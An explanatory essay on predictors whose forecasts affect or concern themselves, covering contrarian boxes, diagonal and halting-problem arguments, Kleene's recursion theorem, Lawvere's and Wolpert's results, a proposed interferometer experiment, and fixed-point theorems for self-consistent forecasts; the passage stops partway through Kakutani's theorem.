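# Predictors that model themselves: diagonal arguments, fixed points and reflective oracles

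## Predictors whose forecasts can be read

A predictor is any procedure that outputs a forecast about a future event, either a definite answer or a probability. Most forecasting theory assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event, which is true of eclipses but often false of social events. Economic forecasts move market prices, and election forecasts change turnout (*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, 2025). The economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority would prompt activity that changed the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) retells his argument and adds newer cases. A video site that predicts a visitor will like a clip displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely, and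 a navigation service that predicts an empty road sends drivers onto it. Machine-learning researchers call the phenomenon performative prediction.

Computability theory and agent foundations (the study of idealised reasoners that are part of the world they reason about) deal with an extreme version of the same problem. The predictor is assumed to have complete information and as much computing power as it can use, and the question is whether it can still hold correct beliefs about a world that contains it and reacts to the forecasts it announces.

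### A box with a display

Suppose a box has a display on which a predictor announces the probability p that the box will print 1. The box reads the display and then prints 0 or 1. The *report* is the displayed forecast, which other processes can read before the event. Anything the predictor computes but does not display is not a report. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who answered Morgenstern in 1954, made the same distinction between private predictions, which have no causal power, and public ones, which may change what happens.

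The box's *reaction function* f gives the probability f(p) that the box prints 1 once the display shows p. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call it the response function and write it as R, but their function returns an outcome scaled to lie between 0 and 1, such as a price, rather than a probability. Three boxes are enough for most purposes.

In the first, f(p) = 0.7 whatever the display shows, so the report has no effect. The second is a mild contrarian with f(p) = 1 − p: if the display shows 0.9, it prints 1 only one time in ten. The third is a strict contrarian, with f(p) = 1 when p is below 1/2 and f(p) = 0 otherwise. It leaves nothing to chance, and it is the standard example of a *contrary process*, meaning a process that reads the report about its own output and then outputs whatever the report called less likely. (At exactly 1/2 neither output is less likely, and the box prints 0 by stipulation.)

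| Report p | f(p), no effect | f(p), mild contrarian | f(p), strict contrarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |

A report is correct if it equals the probability that results from announcing it. A report of 0.7 is correct for the first box, and 0.5 is correct for the mild contrarian. No report is correct for the strict contrarian, including those not listed in the table.

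The strict contrarian is very easy to build. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a device with a red and a green light that takes in a prediction of which colour it will flash and then flashes the other. She notes that a short deterministic program can do the same. A process can also be contrarian when everyone involved behaves sensibly and nobody intends to defy the forecast. In an example from *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), policy makers impose social distancing exactly when the forecast probability of many Covid cases exceeds 1/2, and distancing keeps the cases few. This example matches the third box except at the tie, when the forecast is exactly 1/2.

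Real reactions usually lie somewhere between these cases. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models two such reactions. Under "drift", the probability moves part of the way towards the report. If it would have been 0.7 with no forecast, a report of p makes it f(p) = αp + 0.7(1 − α), and setting α = 0 gives the first box. Under "reversion", an extreme report pulls the probability towards 1/2, as when supporters of a candidate who looks certain to win stay at home. With the same starting probability of 0.7, a report of 1 lowers it to 0.5, and a report of 0.5 leaves it unchanged.

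### Influence, embedding and questions about oneself

The contrarian box combines three relations worth separating: a report may influence the event it is about, a predictor may be part of the world it models, and somebody may ask a predictor about its own output.

The number on the display can change what the box prints only if the display and the box belong to the same causal order. Rummens and Cuypers (2009) build their analysis on this point in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*. They imagine a deterministic universe in which one subsystem writes 0 or 1 on a slip of paper to predict whether another subsystem will later choose 0 or 1. An observer outside the universe can work out from the laws and the initial state what the slip will show and what the choice will be, and then set its own prediction equal to the choice. This gives three equations in three unknowns. For the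 subsystem with the slip, the laws and the initial state already fix both the slip and the choice, and a correct prediction also requires the two to be equal. This gives three equations in two unknowns, and whether they have a solution depends on the details of the case.

A forecaster inside the universe can have some of the outsider's advantage by keeping its forecast private. Someone who sees 0.9 on the strict contrarian's display, and whose own forecast is in a sealed envelope, knows that the box will print 0. The difficulty affects only the predictor whose number the box reads, and does not come from any randomness in the box.

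A predictor can be part of the world it predicts without affecting it appreciably. Because gravity has infinite range, the computers astronomers use to predict Jupiter's position pull on the planet, but as Rummens and Cuypers say, the astronomers may safely ignore this effect. A predictor can also influence the world without appearing in its own model. A navigation service that models only roads and cars can change the traffic, and its forecasts will then be systematically wrong. Including the predictor in its own model is a separate and much more demanding task. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) attempts this for agents whose candidate universes include ones inhabited by agents that use the same predictor.

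A predictor can be asked about its own output without any box. Ismael's example asks whether the answer about to appear on the predictor's display is "no". If it displays "no", the true answer is "yes", and if it displays "yes", the true answer is "no", so it is wrong either way. If the question asks about "yes" instead, either answer is correct. In both versions the event is the report itself, which is the tightest form of dependence on the report. An event can also depend on the report without being the report, as a contrarian box's printout does. But a question about either contrarian box still leads back to the predictor, because working out what the box will print requires the number on the display, and that number is the one the predictor is trying to work out. With the first box it can skip this step, because the answer is 0.7 whatever the display shows.

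The box can do the opposite of what the predictor announces without reading the announcement. In a version the philosopher Michael Scriven proposed in 1965, the display is taped over, but the box is given everything the predictor knows, including its method. The box calculates what the predictor will announce and does the opposite. No signal passes from the report to the box, yet the printout still depends on p through the same f. Rummens and Cuypers treat the difference as insignificant, because a shared causal history can produce the same dependence as a display. That seems right as far as the equations go, but the box must now be able to compute the predictor while the predictor is computing the box, and the equations don't show whether programs can do this.

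### Turing machines and oracles

The standard way to define "program" precises is with the Turing machine. Alan Turing described it in the 1930s to investigate the extent and limitations of what can be computed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*. The machine has a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape of squares. At each step it reads the symbol on one square. Depending on that symbol and its current internal state, it writes a symbol, moves one square along and enters a new state. Some states end the run, and the tape then holds the output. Ordinary programming languages cannot compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. Turing also argued that the machine captures every mechanical, step-by-step procedure. Tamburrini (1998), in *Turing machines*, explains that this claim is important because it turns a theorem about what Turing machines cannot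 do into a limit on every computing agent.

A *probabilistic* Turing machine can also flip coins. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) allows coins with any rational probability of heads, so a machine without input has a definite probability of returning 1. All three boxes are easy to program as such machines, provided the display shows a rational number. The first flips a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the mild contrarian flips one that lands heads with probability 1 − p, and the strict contrarian needs only a comparison.

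The *halting problem* is to find one procedure that takes the text of any program and an input, and correctly determines whether the program eventually stops on that input. If we run the program and it stops, we have the answer, but if it is still going after a billion steps, we don't know whether it will stop later or run forever. An argument closely related to the contrarian box shows that no Turing machine solves the halting problem.

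Theorists nevertheless want to reason about machines that have such answers available, so they use *oracle machines*. An oracle machine is an ordinary program that can also put questions to a black box, the oracle, and use the answers. MIT's lecture slides *Oracles and Self-Reference* describe this as an extra kind of if-statement, "if z is in B, do this, else do that", which takes one step even when no algorithm can decide membership in B. Turing introduced these machines in 1939. Nobody proposes to build one, but theorists use them to study what a program could compute if it had a given piece of uncomputable information. An oracle for the halting problem determines which ordinary programs stop, but not which programs equipped with that same oracle stop. A stronger oracle can determine that, but not which programs equipped with the stronger oracle stop.

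### A program that holds its own source code

The box with the taped display needs the predictor's source code, and the predictor needs the box's. It is natural to suspect that this is already impossible, since a text that contains a full copy of itself in quotation marks would have to be longer than itself. The way out is for a program to *construct* its text rather than contain it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the mechanism as a data part, which holds a template of the program, and an instruction part, which fills the template with the data itself. Its Python example, without the type annotation, is one line long:

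```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The string between the outer quotation marks is the template. The instruction at the end puts a quoted copy of the template into the slot marked %r, turns the doubled percent sign into a single one, and prints the result, which matches the line above character for character. The program uses the string twice, as text to print and as text to quote, so the string doesn't have to contain a copy of itself.

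*Kleene's recursion theorem*, which Stephen Kleene first proved in the 1930s, shows that a program can use its own text in any computation, not only print it. Fenner's *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation* (2024) gives a version in which, for any program A that expects a program text and an input w, there is a program R that, on input w, behaves exactly as A does when given R's own text and w. To prove this, let F be a program that accepts any program text M and returns the text of a new program with the instructions "run M on M's own text and call the result r; then run A on r and w". Let R be the program that F returns when given its own text. R's instructions are then to run F on F's text, call the result r, and run A on r and w. Running F on F's text returns R, so r is R's own text, which A receives along with w. A programmer may therefore write "obtain your own source code" as a line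 in any algorithm.

Raymond Smullyan's two-program version gives each program its own text and the other's. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (Imamura, 2026) applies it to two servers that do not trust each other and must each check a fingerprint of the other's code before sending confidential data. If engineers paste B's fingerprint into A, A's fingerprint changes and they have to update it in B, which changes B's fingerprint, and so on forever. Imamura's tool instead puts the same block of data, with templates for both programs, into each of them. Either program can then rebuild the other's source from the block, byte for byte, when it needs it. Lack of access to the other program's code is therefore not the obstacle to mutual prediction.

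### Two programs that run each other

The obvious way to predict a program whose code you have is to run it. Suppose the predictor runs the box to see what it prints, and the box with the taped display runs the predictor to see what it announces. If the predictor finishes after *a* steps, its run contains a complete run of the box, which must have finished in some smaller number of steps *b*. But the box's run contains a complete run of the predictor, so *a* is smaller than *b*. This is impossible, so neither program ever finishes. A faster computer doesn't help, because the argument depends on the number of steps, not on how long they take.

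The programs are well defined, but they never produce an output. Fenner sets a one-program version as an exercise, in which a machine runs itself on the empty input and then returns the opposite verdict. This machine loops forever, so there is no contradiction. A cleverer predictor could sometimes deduce the other program's output from its text without running it, as anyone can for the first box. Fallenstein and colleagues observe that a procedure that could do this for every program would allow a liar's paradox, a program that looks up its own output and returns the other one. An oracle for the halting problem does not help the predictor either if the other program may also consult an oracle.

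The programs can avoid the looping if they may flip coins. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, start from a design by Oesterheld in which each program answers immediately with a small probability ε and otherwise runs the other. Eventually one program answers immediately, and the answers pass back up the chain. With ε = 0.1, the chain is ten runs long on average. The design fails when three programs each run both of the others, because each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, or 1.8 here, so the tree of simulations can grow without end. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by controlling the random numbers that the simulated copies receive, so that each layer is shallower than the one above.

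A predictor can halt with probability 1 and still forecast about as well as a coin flip. Suppose the predictor and the taped box each answer 1 outright with probability ε = 0.1 and otherwise simulate the other. After simulating, the predictor repeats the box's simulated output, while the box prints the opposite of the predictor's simulated answer. Both halt with probability 1, but the predictor's answer matches the box's printout only about half the time, because the simulated box uses different coin flips from the box that prints.

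## The diagonal argument against a perfect forecast

Coin flips stop the predictor and the taped box from running each other forever, but they don't make the predictor right. If the report must be a definite 0 or 1, and a strict contrarian box reads it before acting, every predictor is wrong about that box, no matter how much it knows or how fast it runs. The proof is a *diagonal argument*, which shows that no item on a list can be right about everything. It does this by building a case that differs from each item's own answer about itself.

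The name "diagonal argument" goes back to a proof that Georg Cantor published in 1891. Suppose a table has a row for each predictor and a column for each box, and each cell holds what that predictor announces about that box. We build box 1 to print the opposite of what predictor 1 announces about it, box 2 to print the opposite of what predictor 2 announces, and so on down the diagonal that gives the argument its name.

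| | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor 1 announces | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Predictor 2 announces | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Predictor 3 announces | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The box prints | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Predictor 2 is right about box 1, and predictor 1 is right about box 3, but each predictor is wrong about the box with its own number. Adding more predictors doesn't help, because for each one we add, we can build a new box that it gets wrong.

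### Five premises

For one predictor and one box, the argument needs five premises:

1. The predictor always answers.
2. Its answer is definite, either 0 or 1.
3. The answer comes before the box prints.
4. The box can read the answer or work it out for itself.
5. The box can print the opposite of an answer it has.

The predictor always gives a definite answer x, which is 0 or 1. The box has x by the time it prints, so it prints y = 1 − x. The forecast is correct only if y = x, which would require x = 1 − x, and neither 0 nor 1 satisfies this equation. Rummens and Cuypers write the equation as P = not-P. They derive it from two conditions, that the predicted system learns the prediction and that it does the opposite of any prediction it learns. Their set-up also requires the predictor to write a 0 or a 1 on its slip at a fixed time before the choice, so there is always a definite answer by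 then.

Running the experiment produces an ordinary result. Rummens and Cuypers add a default rule, under which a predictor that finds no solution announces 0. The box then prints 1. Everybody, including the predictor, can work this out in advance, but the predictor can't correctly announce it, because announcing 1 would make the box print 0.

Dropping any one of the premises removes the contradiction. The easiest to drop is that the predictor always answers. A predictor that may pass can avoid ever being wrong, and one that predicts programs is easy to write. It runs the program for a million steps, reports the output if there is one, and otherwise passes. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, counts a refusal to answer as another failure to predict. That is fair if the claim is that everything can be predicted, but it is less of an objection if someone only needs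 the answers they get to be reliable.

If the answer can be a probability instead of just 0 or 1, a report of 0.5 is correct for the mild contrarian, but there is still no correct report for the strict contrarian.

Rummens and Cuypers consider a predictor of unlimited speed facing a system of limited speed. If the predictor can choose when to announce its prediction, it can make a correct one by waiting until the system no longer has time to react. But the faster the system is, the longer the predictor has to wait, and eventually it is "predicting" an event that is practically under way. They therefore fix the time of the announcement in advance.

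The predictor can also be right if the box neither reads the predictor's answer nor works it out, as with the forecast in the sealed envelope. Rummens points out that acting on a private forecast is still risky, because the predicted person may discover it from what the predictor does. The box must also be unable to work the answer out, which usually requires the predictor to have more computing power than the box. For example, a predictor can be right about every program that stops within a million steps, by running each one. No program in that class has time to run this predictor on its own text and then print the opposite.

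The remaining premise is that the box can print the opposite of the prediction. It fails for what Rummens and Cuypers call a "fatalist" mechanism, which does whatever was predicted, so every prediction about it comes true. The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested in 1968 that a deterministic universe could contain a "book of life", a complete and correct biography that its subject reads without falsifying it. Rummens and Cuypers reply that such a book could exist only if every equation x = f(x) created by reading it happened to have a solution, which the laws of the universe don't ensure. Inverting a bit takes a single instruction, so it is hard to deny that the box could print the opposite in any world with ordinary machinery.

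### Programs and the halting problem

In the case of programs, we don't have to assume that the box can work out the answer. Kleene's recursion theorem, by which a program can obtain its own text, provides it. Let P be any program that takes the text of a program and always returns 0 or 1, as a forecast of what that program will return. Now write the program D:

```
d = own source code
x = P(d)
return 1 - x
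```

P always halts, so D halts too. D returns 0 if P forecasts 1 and returns 1 if P forecasts 0, so P is wrong about D either way. The proof uses P only as a subroutine, so it works however P reaches its forecasts, and improving P only changes the code that D runs. Without the assumption that P always halts, P could run forever when given d. D would then run forever too, and P would have made no false forecast.

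Turing's result on the halting problem follows from this. Suppose a program H could correctly determine whether any given program halts. We could then build a predictor that first runs H on the program it is given. If H outputs "halts", the predictor runs the program and reports its output. Otherwise it reports 0. This predictor always answers, and it is right about every program that returns 0 or 1. But the program D built from this predictor also returns 0 or 1, and the predictor is wrong about it, so H cannot exist. The usual textbook proof leaves out the predictor and inverts H directly, with a program that runs H on its own code, loops forever if H outputs "halts", and stops otherwise.

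Suppose we give the predictor an oracle for the halting problem. It can then predict every ordinary program perfectly by the method just described. But D contains the predictor, which uses the oracle, so D is an oracle machine, and the oracle's answers don't cover oracle machines. D can still run the predictor on D's own text and return the opposite, which makes the predictor wrong again. The same argument applies to any stronger oracle that the box can also use, so the predictor needs an oracle that the box doesn't have.

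The game theorist Ken Binmore, whom Fallenstein and colleagues quote, drew a similar conclusion about machines that exchange complete descriptions of themselves before playing a game. He wrote that a universal Turing machine can predict the other players perfectly, but not while taking part in the game itself.

### Lawvere's fixed-point theorem

In 1969 William Lawvere showed that Cantor's theorem, Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the halting problem and other diagonal arguments have a common structure. His theorem concerns two sets, A and B. If each element a of A names a function φₐ from A to B, and every function from A to B is named this way, then every function g from B to B has a fixed point, that is, some b with g(b) = b.

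The proof takes three lines. Given g, define a new function h from A to B by

h(a) = g(φₐ(a)).

Every function from A to B has a name, so h has one. Call it n, so that φₙ = h. Applying h to its own name gives

φₙ(n) = h(n) = g(φₙ(n)),

and so φₙ(n) is a fixed point of g.

The theorem is most useful in reverse. Let B be {0, 1} and let g swap 0 and 1. The swap has no fixed point, so there is no set A whose elements name all the functions from A to {0, 1}. This is Cantor's theorem. (The philosopher Hilary Putnam later turned the same construction against mechanical rules of induction.)

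For the predictor, let A be the set of program texts, and let φₐ(b) be the predictor's forecast of what program a returns on input b. If the predictor always answers and is always right, then every function from texts to {0, 1} that a program can compute has a name, the text of that program. The function 1 − φₐ(a) is one of these, because a program can run the predictor and subtract the result from 1. The swap would then need a fixed point, which it doesn't have. Lawvere's theorem still applies when "every function" means only every function that a program can compute, because he stated it in category theory, where the functions considered need not include all functions.

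With probabilities, B becomes the interval [0, 1] and the swap becomes g(p) = 1 − p, which has the fixed point 1/2. Every continuous function from [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point, so the theorem produces no contradiction if we allow only continuous functions. The strict contrarian's reaction function jumps from 1 to 0 at p = 1/2, and the contradiction returns if we allow functions like that. Even without the contradiction, a predictor with exact probabilities may not exist, because Lawvere's theorem derives fixed points from names, and the converse needs a separate argument.

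The function h uses its input twice, once as the name of a function and once as that function's input. *The No Barber Principle* (Lawrence, 2026) proposes to block diagonal arguments by preventing this reuse, working in a mathematical setting that has no general copying operation. Quantum theory is such a setting, since no procedure can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. Lawrence proposes the restriction for the internal rules of an information-theoretic game and doesn't claim that all circularity comes from copying. The restriction doesn't block the diagonal argument against predictors, because a program's text is ordinary information that anybody can copy.

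### Determined, but not predictable from inside

Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and every position in nature and could calculate without limit, so that it would know the future as surely as the past. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether contrary processes refute him, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing two claims. A universe is *deterministic* if its state at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every later time. It has what Rummens and Cuypers call *embedded predictability* if some subsystem can predict everything that will happen in it. Determinism, so defined, doesn't require a predictor. A box that inverts its display can be fully deterministic, but a universe that contains one lacks embedded predictability.

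Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a predictor cannot fully predict its own future, even in classical physics. Rummens and Cuypers divide his case into three arguments. Two depend on the difficulty of storing in a machine a complete description of that machine, including the process of describing itself. Self-printing programs remove only part of this difficulty, because a program's text contains much less information than the state of every memory cell at a given moment. The other argument uses Gödel's work to claim that a computer cannot determine in advance whether it will be able to answer a certain mathematical question about the consistency of the information it will then hold. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a predictor need not try to answer such a question. Its designer can make it respond to every mathematical question with an error message, which is perfectly predictable.

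In Scriven's 1965 version, the source of the taped-box example, the chooser is a person and the argument doesn't depend on mathematical questions. Scriven concluded that human behaviour is essentially unpredictable, because the available information must imply either a false prediction or no prediction. Rummens and Cuypers accept that the predictor cannot derive the choice. But they argue that the information does imply it, since the observer they imagine outside the universe could infer the choice from the same information.

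David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied to Scriven in 1966 that his argument needs two assumptions which may be incompatible. The predictor must have enough time and information to finish working out the choice, and the chooser must have enough to finish repeating the predictor's calculation. But how much each needs depends on how much calculation the other does, and there may be no amounts that are enough for both. If each simulates the other in full, no amounts are enough, just as two programs cannot run each other to the end. On this account, the predictor fails because it runs out of time, and human choices are not essentially unpredictable.

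Rummens and Cuypers answer that speed doesn't matter if the prediction is announced at a set time and the chooser only has to read it. They also consider a race in which each party keeps revising its answer in response to the other. The faster one wins, but one case in which the chooser is faster shows that the predictor cannot foresee everything. Lewis and Richardson's objection therefore succeeds against the taped box, where the chooser has to calculate, but not against the box with a display, where more time would not help the predictor.

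Victor Gijsbers renewed the debate in 2021 with an example that depends on *undecidability*, meaning that no mechanical procedure can settle the question. He claimed that every version of the paradox stems from undecidability. Rummens replied that some versions are fully decidable. This is clearly true of the box with a display, because its rule is one line long and the predictor can know exactly what will follow each announcement. Undecidability matters when the box has to compute what an arbitrary predictor will announce. Rummens also admits that predictability from outside the universe is poorly defined, because nobody can specify an outside observer's powers, and he suggests dropping the concept. Even without it, being determined still differs from being predictable from inside the universe, since determinism concerns only states and laws.

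Ismael (2019) treats the puzzle as a question in physics and asks what would happen if somebody built the contrary device and gave it the prediction of a machine that knew the laws and the initial conditions. She answers that no such all-predicting machine can exist in a universe where people can build contrary devices. She also uses the case to argue against the view that laws of nature govern what happens. In an earlier chapter, *The Paradox of Predictability* (2016), she argued that a person can adopt and carry out a policy of defying announced predictions even if the laws are deterministic.

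Researchers disagree about whether this has anything to do with free will. Rummens and Cuypers think that unpredictability is neither sufficient nor necessary for freedom. It isn't sufficient because a machine without a mind can defy every prediction. It isn't necessary because somebody who hears a prediction that they will help a neighbour mend a shed, and sees no reason not to, still helps freely. In a preprint, Takács holds that a deterministic agent cannot predict its own future states even in an abstract sense, and regards this as important for the possibility of free will. By contrast, Syrakos (2024) argues in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* that the paradox has no implications for the predictability of deterministic systems. The five premises support a conclusion between these last two. They rule out a predictor that is part of the universe and always announces correct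 forecasts, even to contrary listeners. But they don't prevent other predictors from being right about the same events, and they don't make the events any less determined.

### Wolpert's inference devices

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) showed that even a universe without mechanisms like the contrarian box could not contain a perfect predictor, if a perfect predictor must be able to answer every yes-or-no question about the universe. Its framework also covers observation and memory. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives simpler definitions.

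Let U be the set of all complete histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An *inference device* is a pair of functions on U. The setup X(u) is how the device is configured in history u, including the question it must answer. The conclusion Y(u) is its answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no, and each answer must occur in at least one history. Let Γ(u) be any feature of the universe with at least two possible values, such as whether the sky over Greenwich is cloudy at noon. The device *infers* Γ if, for every possible value γ, some setup x guarantees a correct answer to the question "is Γ equal to γ?". This means that in every history where X(u) = x, the device answers yes if Γ(u) = γ and no otherwise.

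Wolpert gives an example with only three possible histories:

| History | Setup X | Conclusion Y | Feature Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 (yes) | 1 |
| b | 2 | −1 (no) | 1 |
| c | 1 | −1 (no) | 2 |

Setup 1 guarantees a correct answer to "is Γ equal to 1?", because the device answers yes in history a and no in history c. Setup 2 guarantees a correct answer to "is Γ equal to 2?", because it occurs only in history b, where "no" is correct. So the device infers Γ. The definition is lenient, and Wolpert notes that a device gets credit even for being right by accident. This leniency makes his results stronger, because he is proving what devices cannot do.

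His first theorem is that for every device there is a feature it doesn't infer. To prove it, let the feature Γ be the device's own conclusion Y. The device would need a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "is Y equal to −1?", so it would have to answer yes exactly when it answers no. This is Ismael's question about whether the predictor's display will show "no".

In a deterministic universe, Wolpert can turn a question about the device's own answer into a question about the future. He takes all the states the universe could be in at 11 o'clock with Laplace's intellect thinking "yes", and considers the set of states that the laws turn these into by noon. Before 11, he asks the intellect whether the universe will be *outside* this second set at noon. If it answers yes at 11, the universe will be inside the set, and if it answers no, the universe will be outside, so both answers are wrong.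 No process has to read the answer or defy it, because the state at noon already reflects what the intellect thought at 11.

The theorem doesn't depend on particular laws of physics, chaos, quantum uncertainty or a limit on computing power. It holds even if the device answers after the event, or if somebody has programmed the correct answer into it. It also applies to a team of intellects with an overseer who assigns the questions, because the whole team counts as one device. The theorem does require that the questions the device must get right include some about its own answer, or about later traces of that answer. For many purposes, a device doesn't need to get those questions right. Every device fails to infer some feature of the universe, but Wolpert also proved that for every feature there is some possible device that infers it.

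His second theorem concerns two devices. He calls them *distinguishable* if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Two distinguishable devices cannot infer each other. Suppose two such devices, Alice and Bob, could. Then Bob has a setup in which he correctly answers "is Alice's answer yes?", so his answer always equals hers. Alice has a setup in which she correctly answers "is Bob's answer no?", so her answer is always the opposite of his. Because the devices are distinguishable, both setups occur together in some history, where Bob's answer would have to be the opposite of itself. *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I*, an earlier version of the work, concludes that even a finite, classical universe without chaos cannot contain two infallible scientists.

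Wolpert calls some of these proofs "almost trivial" and thinks they are interesting for what they imply. He also warns against an older and stronger claim, that a prediction about someone's future can never account for the effect of their learning it. Control engineers routinely account for such effects.

### A proposed laboratory version

In August 2026, Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues described how a laboratory could produce a failure of this kind, in *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control*. They present a theorem, estimates of the resources the required circuit would need, and a design for an optical experiment. They did not build or run the experiment, and they say in their data statement that the study created no new data.

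The theorem applies to any deterministic predictor that takes a description of an experiment and answers by a known deadline. It assumes a class of experiments in which the controller can run the predictor on a description and use the answer to choose a setting during the same run. For every such predictor, Wani and colleagues construct an experiment in that class whose recorded bit is the opposite of the forecast. The experiment is the program D with a clock and a measuring instrument attached. Kleene's theorem gives the controller a description of its own experiment, the controller runs the predictor on that description, and the deadline ensures that the answer arrives before the measurement. The experiment's self-referential program is only a fixed number of bits longer than the predictor. If the predictor runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some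 fixed power of the length of its input, so does the whole experiment.

The optical version uses a Mach–Zehnder interferometer, which splits the path of a single photon in two, shifts the phase of the light on one path, and recombines the paths. The phase determines which of two detectors clicks. A phase of 0 sends the photon to detector 0, and a phase of π sends it to detector 1. The controller runs the predictor and picks the phase that sends the photon to the detector that was not predicted. Real interferometers sometimes send the photon to the wrong detector. By the error formula that Wani and colleagues derive, an instrument with 98% fringe visibility, a measure of how cleanly the two paths interfere, would do so about 1% of the time even if everything else worked perfectly.

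The design also requires the photon to stay in flight until the controller has set the phase. Light travels about 200 metres through optical fibre in a microsecond, so a predictor that takes a millisecond would need about 200 kilometres of fibre. The theorem itself only requires the phase to be set before the photon reaches it, so an experimenter could launch the photon after the calculation has finished.

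The contradiction does not depend on quantum physics. Wani and colleagues say that the obstruction is computational and that classical reversible circuits would be enough in principle. A controller that switches on one of two lamps would defeat the predictor just as well. Running the experiment would therefore test the optics and the timing but not the theorem, which follows from the premises alone.

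Wani and colleagues also argue that random bits would not help the predictor, because the controller reads the bit the predictor produced and inverts it. This is correct for the copy of the predictor that runs inside the experiment. But a second copy outside, which flips its own fair coin, would match the recorded bit half the time. If the predictor were deterministic, the outside copy would also be wrong, since all copies give the same answer. Wani and colleagues leave predictors that announce probabilities to future work.

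For practical use, Wani and colleagues propose a design rule that denies the controller access to the forecast. In what they call a *Gödel-safe* architecture, the output of a program that analyses the experiment's description cannot influence, during the run, any setting that affects the predicted result. The controller may still react to sensor readings, and engineers may log the analysis or use it to configure later runs. Existing error-correction systems for quantum computers already follow the rule, because their decoders (the programs that choose the corrections) use measured error signals and never receive a description of the program being run. Future decoders might break the rule if they inspected their own queue of pending instructions to save time, so designers would have to give up that kind of optimisation. The theorem concerns only the worst case, and Wani and colleagues acknowledge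 that a predictor that fails on its own contrary experiment may still be accurate on nearly all the experiments people actually run.

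## Self-consistent forecasts and the theorems that guarantee them

If a predictor may announce a probability instead of a definite 0 or 1, it can often be right about a box that reacts to the announcement. A *self-consistent forecast* is a report p that is still correct after the predictor has announced it, which means that

f(p) = p.

In other words, p is a fixed point of the reaction function f. Whether one exists depends only on f, so we can look for one without knowing how the predictor works.

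### Continuous reactions

Every continuous reaction function, meaning one whose graph has no jumps, has at least one self-consistent forecast. To prove this, let g(p) = f(p) − p, the amount by which the true probability exceeds the report. Because f(p) is a probability, it lies between 0 and 1, so g(0) is at least 0 and g(1) is at most 0. Since f is continuous, g is too. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that starts at or above 0 and ends at or below 0 must equal 0 somewhere along the way, so f(p) = p for some p.

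Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the same argument as a drawing. In a square with the report on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis, the two are equal along the diagonal. Any line drawn from the left edge to the right edge without lifting the pencil or leaving the square must touch that diagonal.

For a straight-line reaction, finding the fixed point takes one line of algebra. For the mild contrarian, solving p = 1 − p gives p = 0.5. A weaker contrarian might print 1 with probability 0.9 if the display shows 0 and 0.3 if it shows 1, so f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p. Setting this equal to p gives 1.6p = 0.9, so p = 0.5625.

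If the event has more than two possible outcomes, the report is a list of probabilities that add up to 1, and f turns the announced list into the list of true probabilities. The pencil argument no longer works, because with three outcomes the possible reports fill a triangle, and f can move a point of the triangle in any direction. We can use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem instead. By this theorem, every continuous function from a closed, bounded and convex set to itself has a fixed point, in any finite number of dimensions. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, as the set of possible reports does. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues use the theorem this way in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, for forecasts over any finite number of outcomes.

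For example, suppose a forecaster announces the probability that each of three beaches will be the busiest, and visitors respond by moving from beach 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. Each beach's true probability is then the one announced for the beach its visitors came from, so announcing (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) produces (0.1, 0.6, 0.3). This reaction rotates the triangle of possible reports by a third of a turn, and the only fixed point is the centre, which gives each beach a probability of 1/3. Removing the centre would leave no fixed point, which is why the theorem doesn't hold in general for sets with holes.

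### Reactions with a threshold

The strict contrarian has no self-consistent forecast, because at p = 1/2 its graph jumps from above the diagonal to below without touching it.

We can restore a self-consistent forecast by changing what the box does at a single point. If it flips a fair coin when the display shows exactly 1/2, then f(1/2) = 1/2, although every other report is still wrong. The coin's probability of giving 1 must equal the threshold. If a box prints 1 for reports below 0.7 and 0 for reports above it, its coin must give 1 with probability 0.7. With a fair coin, f(0.7) would be 0.5, and there would again be no fixed point.

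Shizuo Kakutani generalised Brouwer's theorem in 1941 to cover cases like this. In his version, the reaction to a report is a set F(p) of probabilities, any of which the box may use. For the strict contrarian, F(p) contains only 1 when p is below 1/2 and only 0 when p is above it, and F(1/2) is the whole interval from 0 to 1. The graph now includes a vertical line at 1/2, which crosses the diagonal. Kakutani's theorem states that on a closed, bounded and convex set there is some p that belongs to F(p), provided that two conditions hold:

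- Every F(p) is convex and has at least one member.
- The graph of F is closed. If a sequence of reports approaches p, and permitted reactions to them approach q, then q is a permitted reaction to p.

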